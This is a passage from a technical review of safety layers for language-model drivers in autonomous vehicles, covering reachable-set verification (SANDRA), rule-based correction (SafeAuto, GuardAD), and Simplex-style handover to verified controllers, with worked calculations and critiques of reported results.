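Traffic rules can take the same form. German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Lin and colleagues calculate this gap, $d_{\text{safe}}$, with the RSS formula, but assume the rear car does not accelerate during its response time. With the paper's values (a response time of 0.4 seconds, braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 12 m/s² for the car in front), a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s needs a gap of 10 + 52.1 − 16.7, or about 45 m. The logical rule requires the gap to exceed $d_{\text{safe}}$ at every step where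 a vehicle is ahead. Two more rules prohibit braking abruptly without a reason and exceeding the speed limit. The software can add all three rules to the formula for each action, or leave them out and check only for collisions.

### Reachable sets

To test a formula, SANDRA calculates a reachable set for each step, which contains all the positions and speeds the ego vehicle could reach by then without hitting anything or breaking the formula. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can speed up or slow down by at most 6 m/s² will be 17 to 23 m further on after one second, at a speed of 14 to 26 m/s. Other road users block some of those positions, and the formula rules out others. If the set is empty at any step, the action cannot be carried out safely, and SANDRA rejects it.

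Irani Liu, Würsching and colleagues, in *CommonRoad-Reach*, describe the software that does the calculation. It divides the set into small pieces and, at each step, does the following:

- It expands every piece by the distance that the car's speed and acceleration limits allow.
- It merges the overlapping results and cuts them into new rectangles.
- It compares the rectangles with the space that other road users occupy, and keeps halving any that overlap until the pieces are clear or too small to matter.
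- It works out which speeds are still possible in the space that remains.

The remaining space forms one or more corridors through the traffic. For example, when another vehicle crosses the road ahead, one corridor may correspond to braking and another to steering around it. A path planner can search inside a corridor instead of across the whole road.

The result depends on which space counts as occupied. SANDRA can use a likely prediction, which gives each vehicle a single expected path. In the highway-env tests, this was the path each car would follow if it kept its current speed. SANDRA can also use a set-based prediction, which counts every position a vehicle could reach within stated limits as occupied. In these tests, the acceleration limit was 12 m/s².

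Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, 10 m behind a car at 20 m/s, and the model proposes to decelerate. If the car in front keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can brake at its limit of 6 m/s² and stay at least about 8 m behind, so a check based on the likely prediction accepts the action. If the car in front brakes at 12 m/s² instead, the two vehicles collide within about 1.2 seconds, even if the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can. A check based on the set-based prediction includes this possibility and therefore rejects the action.

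SANDRA also has a fallback in case all three proposals fail or the language model does not respond in time. While the model is running, the software calculates a fail-safe path that ends in a state the car can maintain indefinitely without a collision. On a motorway, that state could be following the car ahead under a cruise controller with its own safety proof. Lin and colleagues rely on an earlier proof by induction from Pek and Althoff. If the car has a safe plan now, and only starts a new action when that action is verified and leaves it with a safe plan, then it will always have a safe plan.

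### A worked case at a junction

Lin and colleagues demonstrate the method on a street in a German town. The ego vehicle is approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s and is already braking at 2.1 m/s². There is another lane to its right. The user has told the system to drive faster, and GPT-4o returns three proposals in order of preference:

1. accelerate and move to the right lane;
2. keep the present speed and move to the right lane;
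3. decelerate and stay in lane.

The check covers 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. For the first proposal, the reachable set shrinks until it is very small at step 23. At step 24, the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covers all of it, so SANDRA rejects the proposal. A check that ended at 2.3 seconds would have accepted it. The second proposal also fails because no reachable space is left.

The third proposal passes. A path planner finds a suitable path inside the reachable sets, and the proposal still passes when the software switches from likely to set-based predictions of other traffic. In this case, the check corrected a model that had given too much weight to the user's wish for speed, without using any rule about junctions or passengers in a hurry.

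Adding the traffic rules changes the outcome again. The car is going too fast to keep the legal distance by braking gently if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. One rule therefore requires hard braking, while another prohibits it. No proposal satisfies both rules, so the fail-safe plan stops the car. Lin and colleagues avoid a permanent contradiction by counting a fail-safe action as a valid reason to brake abruptly.

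The software rarely rejected all three of GPT-4o's proposals when it checked only for collisions. In the 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one proposal passed 99.8% of the time. However, this check used the other vehicles' recorded movements, which is much easier to pass than a check against every movement they might have made.

### Results in simulated traffic

The closed-loop tests compare SANDRA with DiLu, which had no separate safety layer. Wen and colleagues had already found that DiLu, with 40 stored experiences, completed 70% of its runs on a four-lane road at a traffic density of 2. On a five-lane road at a density of 3, it completed 35% and crashed in most runs. A conventional learned driver, trained over 600,000 episodes on the four-lane road, completed 69% of its runs there, but its performance fell by 85% on the busier road. DiLu's general knowledge therefore helped it adapt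 to new traffic.

Lin and colleagues reran DiLu alongside four versions of SANDRA. In each setting, they ran ten starting layouts three times each, so each figure in the table is the share of 30 runs that had no collision.

| Driver | 4 lanes, density 2 | 4 lanes, density 3 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| SANDRA, likely prediction | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
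| SANDRA, likely prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| SANDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SANDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DiLu's scores are higher here than in its own paper, but each run lasted only 6 seconds (30 decisions of 0.2 seconds), compared with 30 seconds in the original tests.

In the densest four-lane traffic, the success rate rises from 53.3% for DiLu to 73.3% with likely predictions and 100% with set-based ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that likely predictions are not enough, because the real behaviour of traffic can differ from the expected path at critical moments. The results support this conclusion, but the two versions differ in more than the type of prediction, since the likely-prediction check looked 3 seconds ahead and the set-based check only 1.6 seconds.

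In the lightest traffic, the version with likely predictions did worse than DiLu, succeeding in 83.3% of runs against 93.3%. One possible reason is that a check that assumes constant speeds can approve a manoeuvre DiLu would not have chosen, and SANDRA did consider more lane changes. The difference is only three runs out of 30, and it may be smaller. DiLu's 93.3% means it completed 28 runs. A complete run lasts 30 steps, so DiLu should have averaged at least 28.0 steps even if it had crashed immediately in the other two, but the paper reports 27.7. Either DiLu crashed at least once more than the success rate suggests, or the researchers counted its steps differently.

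Based on the same averages, DiLu's 14 failed runs in the densest four-lane setting lasted about 6 steps each, or 1.2 seconds. Lin and colleagues note that most runs in highway-env begin with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead. The experiment therefore largely measures how well each system recovers from a dangerous starting position, which is a useful ability but different from choosing well in ordinary traffic. In the one crash that the paper illustrates, DiLu hit the car in front at step 8. From the same start, SANDRA braked several times to open a gap before following the model's choices.

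With likely predictions and the three traffic rules, SANDRA had one collision in 90 runs (third row of the table). A minimum-distance rule similar to RSS therefore prevented nearly as many crashes as calculating everything that other drivers might do. This is the table's strongest evidence against the argument that only set-based prediction is adequate. However, the fail-safe action was active in about 25% of steps with the rules, compared with only 4% to 8% with set-based predictions alone, so the car covered less ground with the rules. This evidence suggests that the main practical benefit of set-based prediction is that the car brakes less often for about the same safety.

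These percentages are a lower bound on how often SANDRA changed the model's decisions. They count only fail-safe actions and leave out every step in which the second or third proposal replaced the first.

Even when the car avoided collisions, it often broke traffic rules. With set-based predictions alone, it obeyed all three rules in only 13 to 17 of the 30 steps, and with the rules added, in about 20 or 21. Much of the shortfall came from abrupt braking.

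### What "provably safe" depends on

Lin and colleagues describe the verified actions as provably safe, but the proof assumes that other road users stay within certain traffic rules and physical limits. A driver going the wrong way along a motorway may violate this assumption. The proof also assumes that the positions of all obstacles are known. In highway-env the simulator supplies them exactly, but in a real car the calculation would not account for a pedestrian whom the cameras miss.

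The proof by induction also requires a safe starting point. If the ego vehicle begins too close to the car ahead, it may have no safe plan to fall back on, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe action can then fail. Most of their runs began this way, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to the first moments of those runs, when many of DiLu's crashes occurred.

What SANDRA had in those moments was a strong brake. Highway-env has no emergency stop, so the researchers strengthened the "slower" command by setting its speed step to 15 m/s and the controller's time constant to 0.6 seconds. In the controller formula given earlier, $K$ is one divided by the time constant, which makes the initial braking

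$$\frac{15\ \text{m/s}}{0.6\ \text{s}} = 25\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Unless other code limits this braking figure, it is about three times what tyres can manage on dry asphalt and four times the 6 m/s² that SANDRA's own calculation allows. The paper describes the stronger brake only as part of SANDRA, so DiLu may not have had it, which could explain some of the difference between the two systems. The brake does not explain why set-based predictions did better than likely ones, because both versions had the same brake.

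The fail-safe plan matters because every check covers only a limited time. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s. If the gap is now 20 m and the car in front brakes at 12 m/s², the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² and still be about 4 m behind it after 1.6 seconds. The set-based check ends there and passes the action. By then the front car has almost stopped, but the ego vehicle is still moving at more than 15 m/s and would hit it about 0.3 seconds later. Only a verified fail-safe plan that continues to a lasting safe state would rule this out. In highway-env, the strengthened brake was used in place of such a plan. The other cars in the simulator follow a standard formula for ordinary car-following, so they probably seldom brake as hard as this example assumes.

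Calculating reachable sets exactly is usually impractical, so the software calculates somewhat larger ones. Irani Liu and colleagues treat the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction within fixed limits. A real car cannot slide sideways or use its full grip for braking and steering at the same time, so the point can reach everywhere the real car can, and some places it can't.

This makes a rejection more reliable than an approval. If the idealised car has no safe position to reach, neither does the real one, so an empty set proves that the action is unsafe under the chosen prediction. A non-empty set may contain only positions that the real car could never reach. To prove that a safe path exists, a path planner has to find one that the car can drive, as it did in the junction case. In the highway-env tests, the simulator's ordinary controller carried out the approved action instead.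 "Accelerate" could pass because gaining speed gently was safe, and the controller might then accelerate much harder. SANDRA checked again 0.2 seconds later, which limits the danger but is not part of the proof.

The physical limits also have to be right. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in CARLA with a controller restricted to limits derived from RSS. The car followed another vehicle that braked hard to a stop. When the limits assumed dry asphalt but the road was covered in snow, the car succeeded in 9 of 18 runs. It usually kept enough distance from the vehicle in front, but it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. When the limits matched the actual grip, all 18 runs succeeded.

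In that system, a vision-language model looked at the camera image and reported whether the road was dry, wet or snowy, and a table converted the answer into a friction value. The model identified the surface correctly in 99.4% of held-out images from the same simulator. This makes sensible use of the model's general knowledge, but it also makes the guarantee depend on the model again. If the model mistakes snow for a dry road, the software will use the friction value for a dry road, and its proof may not hold on the snow.

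Designers can guard against such errors by assuming the worst, but this can make the car overcautious. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) points out that fast methods of reachability analysis often have this problem, because their conservative assumptions lead them to overestimate the risk. SANDRA's low fail-safe rate with set-based predictions suggests that the problem is manageable on a simulated motorway, at least when the check covers less than two seconds ahead. Over a longer period, each surrounding vehicle could occupy more space, and in a crowded street the blocked areas would soon cover most of the road.

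Lin and colleagues found that the software could check all 12 pairs of actions in less time than GPT-4o took to reply. A program could therefore discard the unsafe pairs and choose among the rest by a simple preference, such as keeping to the lane and the speed limit, with the same guarantee. The language model is useful only if it chooses better among the safe actions than such a program would, and a collision rate cannot measure that. SANDRA also does little to improve the model's choices, because when a proposal fails, the software moves on to the next one without telling the model what was wrong. The model may then make the same mistake a fifth of a second later.

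## Using rules to correct the model's reasoning instead of overruling it

Supporters of the third view want software to send the model the rule it broke and let it choose again. They argue that a veto alone discards what the model has inferred about the scene. The model may have identified that the van ahead is making a delivery, or that children are waiting at the kerb, but if software replaces its choice with a standard brake, that information doesn't affect what the car does next. A model that receives the rule along with its other information about the scene can look for an action that obeys the rule and also suits the situation.

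The weakness of this approach is that the same model that gave the wrong answer also produces the corrected one, and nothing forces it to comply with the rules.

### Supplying risks and laws before the choice

In an early version of the idea, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDrive*, calculated how dangerous each nearby vehicle was and described the result to GPT-4 in words. Their software divides the road into a grid and computes

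$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\text{grid points}} \text{cost} \times \text{expectation}$$

where the expectation is how strongly a driver would expect the car to pass through a point, and the cost is how bad it would be to hit whatever is there. A truck costs more than a car. The software repeats the sum from the viewpoint of the vehicles behind, so a fast car coming up from the rear adds to the total. It then labels each vehicle as a low, medium or high risk. "High" means a score in the top 30% of 500,000 samples, so it is a relative label and doesn't mean that a crash is likely.

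Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on recorded German traffic, with and without these descriptions. They also tested a memory of past cases, similar to DiLu's. The first figure in each cell is the share of decisions that would not have disrupted other vehicles, and the second is the share that matched what the human driver did next.

| Information given to GPT-4 | Junctions | Motorways | Roundabouts |
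|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 77% / 68% | 77% / 70% | 69% / 54% |
| Scene and memory | 86% / 82% | 82% / 87% | 81% / 77% |
| Scene and risk | 95% / 63% | 100% / 61% | 100% / 69% |
| Scene, risk and memory | 100% / 86% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 85% |

The risk descriptions made the decisions safer, but on two of the three datasets they also made them less like a human's. A verbal warning can therefore make a model overcautious, much as a crude veto can. Adding the memory solved this problem, but the researchers had corrected the stored cases using the recorded human actions, the same standard used for scoring. The tests were also small. Every roundabout figure is a multiple of 1/26, to within rounding, so that test may have covered only 26 decisions. GPT-4 took about 20 seconds per decision, and no car carried out the decisions.

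One incident illustrates the argument for informing the model. When Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt to put more weight on the risk levels, GPT-4 moved to the right lane to let a fast car behind it pass. A veto could not have produced that manoeuvre, because it can only reject what the model proposes.

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the local traffic law instead of a risk score. In its system, DriveReg, a vision-language model describes the camera images and writes a short search query. Software searches state laws, city rules, driving manuals and court cases for the paragraphs most similar to the query, then selects the closest sentences within them. GPT-4o uses those sentences to check each possible action, first against binding law and then against safety advice. The system keeps the actions that pass both checks.

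Using rules to correct the model's reasoning helps most when the rules differ from place to place. In one recorded scene, DriveReg rejected a right turn at a red light because the car was in Singapore, whereas many American cities allow it. In another, it judged that accelerating towards an empty pedestrian crossing was legal but unsafe. On written cases involving regional laws or at least three rules, GPT-4o judged legality correctly 86% of the time on its own, 95% with the retrieved law and 99% within the full system. There were only 20 such cases for each of three cities. Cai and colleagues also tested the system on Los Angeles streets, but a human drove while it ran without control of the car, and they report no collision rate.

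Lin and colleagues had much less success when they put three German traffic rules in GPT-4o's prompt. The rules made the model's first choice only slightly safer and made no noticeable difference to how often its choices matched those of human drivers. They explain that a model can interpret a written rule in more than one way and has to work out how the rule applies.

The motorway tests of SANDRA allow a more direct comparison, because GPT-4o had the three rules in its prompt in every version. When the software used likely predictions and checked only for collisions, the car kept the legal following distance in an average of 17 to 23 of the 30 steps, depending on the traffic. When the software also enforced the rules, the average rose to between 27 and 29. The improvement therefore came from enforcement, which also made the car brake much more.

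These results are compatible with DriveReg's. GPT-4o may not have learned that Boston requires drivers to keep right except when passing or preparing to turn left, and retrieval supplies that rule. It has surely learned that drivers should keep a safe distance, but it lacks a reliable way to calculate that distance and act on it, and repeating the rule doesn't provide one.

### Checking the answer and asking again

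A stronger version checks the model's answer in code and sends back only the relevant rule. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one of the first such systems, *SafeAuto*, partly at the self-driving company Nuro. They argue that putting traffic rules in the prompt is not enough, because a model that hallucinates can still choose an illegal action. (A different Zhang led the work on GuardAD.)

SafeAuto uses GPT-4o to turn the California Driver Handbook into logical rules, such as "if there is a stop sign, stop or decelerate". An image detector looks for signs and traffic lights, and each rule has a weight that the software learns from data. One further set of rules favours whatever the language model proposed. The software then looks for the most probable action, using a method called a Markov logic network:

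$$P(\text{outcome}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_f w_f n_f\right)$$

Here $w_f$ is the weight of rule $f$, $n_f$ is the number of times the outcome satisfies it, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model proposes accelerating past a stop sign, the stop-sign rule has a weight of 2, and the rule favouring the model's proposal has a weight of 1. Stopping satisfies only the first rule and accelerating only the second, so stopping is $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.7, times as probable. With the weights reversed, the software would accept the model's proposal, so a rule in such a network is strong evidence rather than an absolute limit.

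If the result contradicts the model's answer, the software changes the question and asks the model again. For free-text answers, it adds a sentence to the question, such as "The ego vehicle should stop". For multiple-choice questions, it removes the options that the rules exclude, which makes that version closer to a filter.

The rule check modestly reduced the share of actions that broke a rule. On BDD-X, a set of annotated driving videos, the share fell from 5.90% to 4.50%, or from about 125 to 96 of the 2,123 test cases. On a second set, DriveLM, it fell from 1.03% to 0.75%, a difference of about two cases. Two other parts of the system, better training on numbers and a search for similar past drives, had already reduced the BDD-X share from 11.64% to 5.90%.

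Another SafeAuto experiment supports the third view more strongly. With the complete system, 92% of actions on BDD-X matched the recorded driver's. When the researchers removed the model's proposal and applied the rules to only the signs, lights and other conditions, the figure fell to 50%. On DriveLM it fell from 75% to 39%. A few dozen rules don't specify what to do in most ordinary scenes, so the system depends on the language model's proposal there.

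### How GuardAD works

The rules in SafeAuto mostly cover signs, lights and lane markings. GuardAD adds the movements of other road users over time, such as a cyclist coming towards the car.

1. Image-recognition software finds the cyclist in the front camera's picture and estimates the position and direction of travel.
2. The software turns these estimates into statements that are either true or false. Here, "a bicycle is approaching in the front centre" is true. Other statements describe traffic lights, the presence of vehicles in each area around the car, and the action that the model proposes.
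3. A rule turns the true statements into a constraint. If a bicycle is approaching in front, the ego vehicle must decelerate or stop.
4. The software weighs the evidence from the last four steps to decide which constraints should apply now.
5. It compares the model's proposed action with those constraints. If the action satisfies all of them, it goes ahead unchanged.
6. If the action breaks a constraint, GPT-4o puts the constraint into words and the software adds them to the original prompt. The driving model then answers again.

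The fourth step uses the same kind of weighted logic as SafeAuto, extended over time. As a simplified example, suppose each recent time step with an approaching cyclist adds 0.5 to the score for "decelerate or stop", and a second rule subtracts 1 to prevent needless interventions. One sighting gives a score of −0.5 and a 38% probability that the constraint applies, while three sightings give +0.5 and 62%. A single mistaken detection is therefore unlikely to trigger a correction, but a cyclist who keeps approaching is likely to.

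A drawback of waiting for evidence is delay. Zhang and colleagues' published formula uses evidence only from the four previous steps. Taken literally, it would not count a pedestrian who steps out in the current frame until the next step.

The check adds little to the average delay because most of the extra work happens only after a violation. With GuardAD, the average response time rose from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds for one driving model and from 2.75 to 3.54 seconds for another. Even on a server with eight data-centre graphics processors, these times are long for a hazard that appears suddenly, since a car at 25 m/s covers 44 m in 1.77 seconds.

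### Results on accident videos

The main test used VRU-Accident, a collection of videos of accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists. According to *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), its questions fall into six categories and cover topics such as the cause of an accident and how to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues tested three language-model drivers: DriveLM (the model, not the dataset of the same name), Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD. GPT-4o read each answer and judged whether it would lead to an accident, so the resulting accident rates are based on predictions rather than observed collisions.

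| Driver | No layer | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 64.1% | 56.1% | 35.6% |
| Dolphins | 89.3% | 67.2% | 32.5% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 53.9% | 50.0% | 43.1% |

A second judge, the language model Qwen-3, ranked the three columns in the same order for every driver. The 32.07% fall Zhang and colleagues report in their summary is the average of the three drops in percentage points.

The benefit varied greatly between drivers. Dolphins had the most accidents without a layer and the fewest with GuardAD, while EM-VLM4AD went from the fewest to the most. This suggests that the ability to use a correction differs from the ability to choose well without one. A fixed override's action, by contrast, does not depend on how well the model interprets a written correction.

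Zhang and colleagues sorted DriveLM's failures by cause. The totals imply about 10,000 judged answers for each version, or roughly 1,000 cases run ten times each.

| Cause of the accident | No layer | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car broke a traffic rule | 1,395 | 617 | 369 |
| Another road user appeared or moved suddenly | 1,316 | 1,178 | 451 |
| The car made another unsafe choice | 1,302 | 1,363 | 1,055 |
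| Other, including recognition errors | 2,400 | 2,456 | 1,685 |

SafeAuto prevented more than half of the accidents caused by broken traffic rules but only a tenth of those caused by sudden movements. GuardAD was designed to prevent accidents caused by sudden movements, and it prevented about two thirds of them. But it reduced unsafe choices that involved neither a traffic rule nor a sudden movement by only 19%. Like fixed limits, corrections help only where somebody has written a relevant rule.

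An ablation shows that both kinds of rule contributed. DriveLM's accident rate was 48.3% with only the statements about traffic rules and the ego vehicle, 53.5% with only those about other road users, and 35.6% with both. Looking back over four steps worked better than looking back over one, though the one-step version still did better than SafeAuto.

### Results in CARLA

Zhang and colleagues also tested DriveLM as a closed-loop driver in CARLA. GuardAD raised the share of routes completed successfully from 8.46% to 12.32%. This is a relative gain of 45.6%, as they report, but the driver still failed on almost 88% of routes. A car can also fail a route without colliding, so the success rate does not directly measure collisions. In their illustrated example, the model was about to turn right by mistake, and the correction prevented both the turn and a collision.

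The CARLA result still matters because the model's decisions affected how the car drove, so a correction that only sounded sensible would not have helped it finish a route. A trial in a physical vehicle gave results consistent with this, but a human drove and the researchers scored the model on the recordings afterwards.

### What revision adds to a forced stop

Whether revision is worthwhile depends on how it compares with simply stopping or slowing the car whenever it would break a constraint. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on the accident videos with DriveLM, changing only the response to a violation. GPT-4o also graded the quality of the answers from 0 to 100.

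| Response to a violation | Accident rate, GPT-4o | Accident rate, Qwen-3 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 81.3% | 42.4 |
| Force the car to stop or slow down | 28.7% | 30.2% | 38.2 |
| Remove the forbidden actions and take the model's next choice | 40.3% | 46.5% | 51.2 |
| Explain the constraint and ask again | 35.6% | 32.8% | 52.2 |

The forced stop was safer than asking the model again. Zhang and colleagues say this is because it was too conservative, and argue that a safeguard is not practical if it stops the car from doing its job. The task scores support their argument, since the forced stop lowered the score by 4 points while asking again raised it by 10.

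But the third row weakens the argument that the model needs an explanation. Removing the forbidden actions without giving the model a reason raised the task score almost as much, so most of the preserved performance came from choosing among the permitted actions by the model's preferences, which SANDRA's ranked list also does. The explanation added one more point to the task score and prevented some further accidents, about 5 per 100 cases according to GPT-4o and 14 according to Qwen-3, so it seems to matter more for safety than for performance.

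The task score is also limited because it grades written answers, and an instruction to stop may score badly as an answer even when it would be good driving. Other evidence for the reply is more convincing. On questions about ordinary driving, GuardAD raised the three drivers' scores by an average of 3 points, so the checks did no visible harm when little was wrong. SafeAuto's rule check also raised the share of actions that matched the human driver's from 91.0% to 92.2% on BDD-X. In CARLA, a layer that only made the car stop would probably not have increased the number of completed routes. These CARLA runs did not include a version with forced stops, which would have shown how much a veto reduces progress.

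### When the model does not comply

The procedure Zhang and colleagues published for GuardAD ends after the model's second answer, so a dangerous action can still go through if the model does not follow the correction or replaces one dangerous action with another. In the accident videos, 369 of the judged answers still led to an accident by breaking a traffic rule. The paper does not separate cases in which the software missed a light or a sign from those in which the model did not follow the correction, though either failure would have the same result on the road.

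A correction also works only if the model can apply the rule it receives. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 14 models with multiple-choice questions about scenes in CARLA. The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 87% of the questions about a single rule correctly. When one rule required an action and another prohibited it, its score fell to 44%. Three smaller models scored between 25% and 27% on these conflicts, about the same as guessing among the four options. Human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of the questions.

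Ma and colleagues then gave five weaker models relevant rules to read and asked them to reason step by step. Average scores rose by only 4 to 7 points. Further training on similar questions brought the total gain to between 22 and 30 points, but the best of the trained models still got only 60% of the conflicts right. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the results show that a correction is most likely to fail when it lists several constraints and no action satisfies them all. A message like "A cyclist is approaching, so slow down" is easier to use because it gives a single rule with a clear answer.

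Training can also teach the rules directly. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a driving model that first learned from expert examples and then received rewards for passing three checks taken from the British Highway Code. Its pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6% on recorded CARLA data. Training this way avoids the delay of a second query. However, the model still failed some checks, and nothing outside it would have stopped those actions.

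Another remedy is to keep correcting the answer until it is acceptable. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) describes a planner that does this without using language. It proposes a short movement, evaluates it and revises it until it meets a safety criterion, without carrying out the unsafe versions. With a slow language model, each extra round would take another second or more, so a real car would need a limit on the number of attempts and a fail-safe action for when they run out.

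Such a design would no longer rely on the model to follow the constraints. The 2023 system by Wang and colleagues already works roughly this way, because its controller applies the same distance limits to GPT-4's second lane choice as to its first. GuardAD could do something similar with little extra computation, because its software has already worked out the constraints by the time the model gives its second answer. The model could still find a better action, but the software would decide whether to allow it.

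## Keeping the language model out of immediate control

The approaches described so far let a language model choose manoeuvres and then deal with its mistakes. The fourth view is that the model should work on a slower timescale, setting a destination, a driving style or a target speed, and leave split-second decisions to a fast conventional controller. The safety layer would then only have to check that controller.

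### Collisions in the best system

Cui and colleagues argue for this division in their review, using results from LaMPilot-Bench, which runs on an extended version of highway-env. Each case includes an instruction, such as moving to the middle lane and driving at 30 mph. The language model generates a short program, and the car runs it. In the most successful version, people commented on each program after its run, the model revised it, and the software stored approved programs for reuse.

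| Driver | Collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula (IDM) | 0.0% | 20.4% |
| Lane-change formula (MOBIL) | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 4.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 1.0% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4, human feedback | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| Human at a keyboard | 0.0% | 98.0% |

Cui and colleagues consider any persistent collision rate, however small, unacceptable on real roads. They conclude that language models should not directly control safety-critical functions, and that a separate, fast control system should keep final authority.

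They trace most of the failures to delay. A language model can't reason at every time step, so it writes a program for the present scene, and the traffic then changes. In one reported case, the ego vehicle was 6.8 m behind a stationary car when it was told to start driving. The model's program checked for stopped cars less than 5 m ahead, so it missed this one, and the ego vehicle could have hit it. A controller that measured the gap ten times a second would probably have stopped in time, even if it took its instructions from the same faulty program.

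The 0.9% collision rate is weak evidence because it probably represents a single collision in 110 cases. Every percentage for the versions with human feedback is a multiple of 1/110, to within rounding. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The percentages in the other rows are consistent with 98 cases, and no collisions in 98 cases is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The benchmark therefore can't show that GPT-4 with feedback crashes more often than the two formulas. The formulas' low completion rates don't show that they drive badly either, because they never receive the instruction. A standard of zero collisions would rule out human drivers on real roads, so it is more useful to compare a system with whatever would drive the car instead.

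### Preferences in a real car

The same review describes a test of the alternative in a Lexus on a test track. When a passenger makes a request such as "Could you drive more conservatively?", GPT-4, running in the cloud, replies with a command that sets the target speed and two values that control how far ahead on the planned path the steering aims. Those two values affect how smoothly the car follows the path. Open-source driving software does the rest of the driving. Before applying a command, the system checks that the code has a valid format and that the values are feasible and safe in the current situation. A delay of a second or two does little harm here because a request for a gentler ride isn't urgent.

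In a second set of trials, a smaller vision-language model in the car adjusted the controllers. The published percentages are consistent with 24 takeovers by the human driver in 105 trips with the standard settings, and 7 in 105 with the model. People took over when they were dissatisfied with the ride, so these results reflect comfort and provide little evidence about collisions.

Preferences still affect safety. When drivers complained during overtaking that the car was too cautious, its time to collision averaged 1.94 seconds, compared with 3.26 seconds for the human-driving baseline. At a junction where the car did not yield, time to collision was 0.89 to 1.04 seconds, compared with 1.14 for the baseline. In ordinary car-following, it was longer than the baseline. A model that sets only a target speed can therefore still reduce the safety margin, so the fast controller has to be able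 to reject that speed.

### Simplex: handing over and handing back

A fast controller may itself be too complex to verify, especially if it is a neural network. An established solution is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but has not been proven safe, with a baseline controller that is simple enough to verify. A decision module switches between them.

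The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the car safe, which may be well before anything looks dangerous. If the car is approaching a stationary queue, the module can leave the advanced controller in charge only if the gap is at least the RSS minimum distance to a stationary car, calculated with the time between checks as the response time. At 20 m/s, with acceleration of up to 3 m/s² between checks and braking of 6 m/s² by the baseline controller, that distance is 36.4 m with a check every 0.1 seconds and 65.6 m with a check every second. A module that checks less often therefore has to switch much earlier.

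If a module uses the same limit for taking control and returning it, the two controllers could alternate all the way to the queue. For example, if the baseline controller takes over at 36.4 m and brakes for 0.1 seconds, the speed falls to 19.4 m/s and the gap to 34.4 m. The formula requires only 34.3 m at that speed, so the module would return control after a single step, and the advanced controller could accelerate again. Designers can prevent this by making the condition for return stricter, for example by requiring an extra 10 m for two full seconds, or by leaving the baseline controller in charge until the car has stopped.

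The proof covers the baseline controller and the decision module, and it holds whatever the advanced controller does. Developers can therefore use a language model as the advanced controller, or replace it with a newer one, without redoing the proof. But like SANDRA's proof, it depends on correct measurements.

### A dual-process test in CARLA

Janssen and colleagues tested a looser version of this pattern in October 2026. Their advanced controller is TransFuser++, a neural network that uses a camera and a laser scanner to predict a target speed and ten points along the path ahead. It is not a language model. They considered using a vision-language model as the safety layer but rejected the idea because such models can be slow and can hallucinate.

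Before the car follows the network's path, software adds up the risk at each point along it from nearby vehicles, lane markings, junctions and the edge of the road. If the highest total exceeds 0.7, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment, a second planner, a model predictive controller, takes over. It looks for the path of least risk towards the same destination, using the ranked traffic rules described earlier.

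In every test, another vehicle ran a red light. The researchers ran each driver once in each of 160 scenarios, which covered every combination of four starting distances, five speeds, two types of vehicle and four junctions. Some of the input, including other vehicles' speeds, came directly from the simulator.

| Scenarios, out of 160, in which the car | Network alone | Network with handover | Newer network alone |
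|---|---|---|---|
| hit the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| hit a tree or fence | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| drove outside its lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Janssen and colleagues report an 89% reduction in collisions, from 48 to 5, but this excludes crashes into trees and fences. With those included, the total fell from 48 to 12, or by 75%. All seven roadside crashes happened at the same junction. The second planner steered away from the other vehicle, but its path required a sharper turn than the car could make. A Simplex baseline controller is supposed to come with a proof that it can recover from any state in which it takes over, and there was no such proof for this planner.

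The newer network, TransFuser v6, had 8 collisions without the handover. The difference between 8 and 12 collisions is too small to show that it was safer, but better training alone achieved about as much as adding a second planner to the older network. The researchers did not test the newer network with the handover.

The paper gives no count of false switches, meaning handovers when the network's own path would have been safe. The older network avoided a collision by itself in 112 of the 160 scenarios, so there was plenty of room for them. The published risk formula suggests how they could arise. For an ordinary car at medium risk, passing at a sideways distance $d$, the risk is

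$$3\,e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \sigma = 1.1w + 0.1$$

where $w$ is the car's width in metres. An oncoming car 2 m wide, passing 3.5 m away in the next lane, scores 0.94, which is enough to trigger a handover in perfectly normal traffic. If the software instead takes $w$ as half the width, the score is 0.04. False switches could therefore be constant or rare, and a test on ordinary roads would be needed to find out.

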